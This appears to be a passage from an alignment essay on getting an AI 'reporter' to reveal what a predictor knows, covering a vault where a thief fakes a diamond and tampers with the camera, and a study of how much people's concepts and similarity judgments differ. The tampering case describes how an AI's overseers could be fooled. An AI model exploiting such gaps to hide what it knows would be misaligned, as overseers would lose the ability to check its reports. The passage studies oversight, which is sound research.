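| **The answer is clear** | A diamond ring on someone's hand | A thief has swapped the diamond for a fake and tampered with the camera |
| **The answer is unclear** | Three women each have a claim to be a child's mother | A plan nobody can follow has rebuilt the diamond from its separate atoms |

One reader suggested that the main worry about the vault concerns cases like the thief's, where the diamond is gone and anyone who knew what had happened would readily say so. A reporter that handled such cases would be extremely useful even if it never answered questions about rebuilt diamonds. Flint's argument gives little reason to think such a reporter is impossible, except that it would have to tell the thief's case from the rebuilt diamond without help from people, who can't inspect either.

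A proof of impossibility would rule out only an automatic method that works from a narrow set of examples. *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that people could still study a predictor's internal model piece by piece until they understood it, and then extend their own concepts to what they had found.

### Do people notice the edge?

If people reliably noticed when their concepts stopped working, Turner and Pope could cite this as proof that the ability exists. People sometimes notice, as when doctors saw that patients on ventilators didn't fit the old definition of death. But Gmelin trusted a frozen thermometer, and the islander Edwin called the aeroplane an ave without hesitating.

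People may also fail to notice that they disagree. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans to compare either ten animals or ten politicians. Each person saw one target, such as a finch, with 36 pairs from the rest of the list, and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target, such as a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

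People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers, using a statistical method that keeps the number of groups low by adding one only if it explains the answers better. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals, and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

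People guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many really did, unless the true figure was above roughly 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared typically believed they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the results showed a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

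These results don't show that people disagree about which animals are finches. Two birdwatchers could identify every finch in a wood and still judge the similarity of whales and penguins differently, and people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may understand "graceful" differently. Marti and colleagues also didn't concentrate on borderline cases, where they thought there might be even more variation. But people who extend a concept by analogy rely on judgments of similarity, so differences that don't matter among ordinary birds could lead them to classify something new differently.

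The guesses are more worrying for the proposal. Flint pointed out that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples, and that they can see when someone has "got it". If people overestimate agreement this much, they may often think someone has got it when that person hasn't. A person who has always identified dogs by their looks will call the robot a dog without hesitating, but an agent can't infer from her confidence what her neighbour, who goes by parentage, would call it.

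An agent could get round this by asking many people separately instead of asking one person how sure she is. If 30% of people would say the robot isn't a dog, there is only about a 3% chance that ten people chosen at random would all say it is. The agent could treat any substantial disagreement as a sign that it had reached the edge of the concept. This would work for the robot, and probably for the visiting pilot. It wouldn't work for the mirrored dog, because owners who had never heard of handed molecules would all see it wagging its tail and agree that it was healthy.
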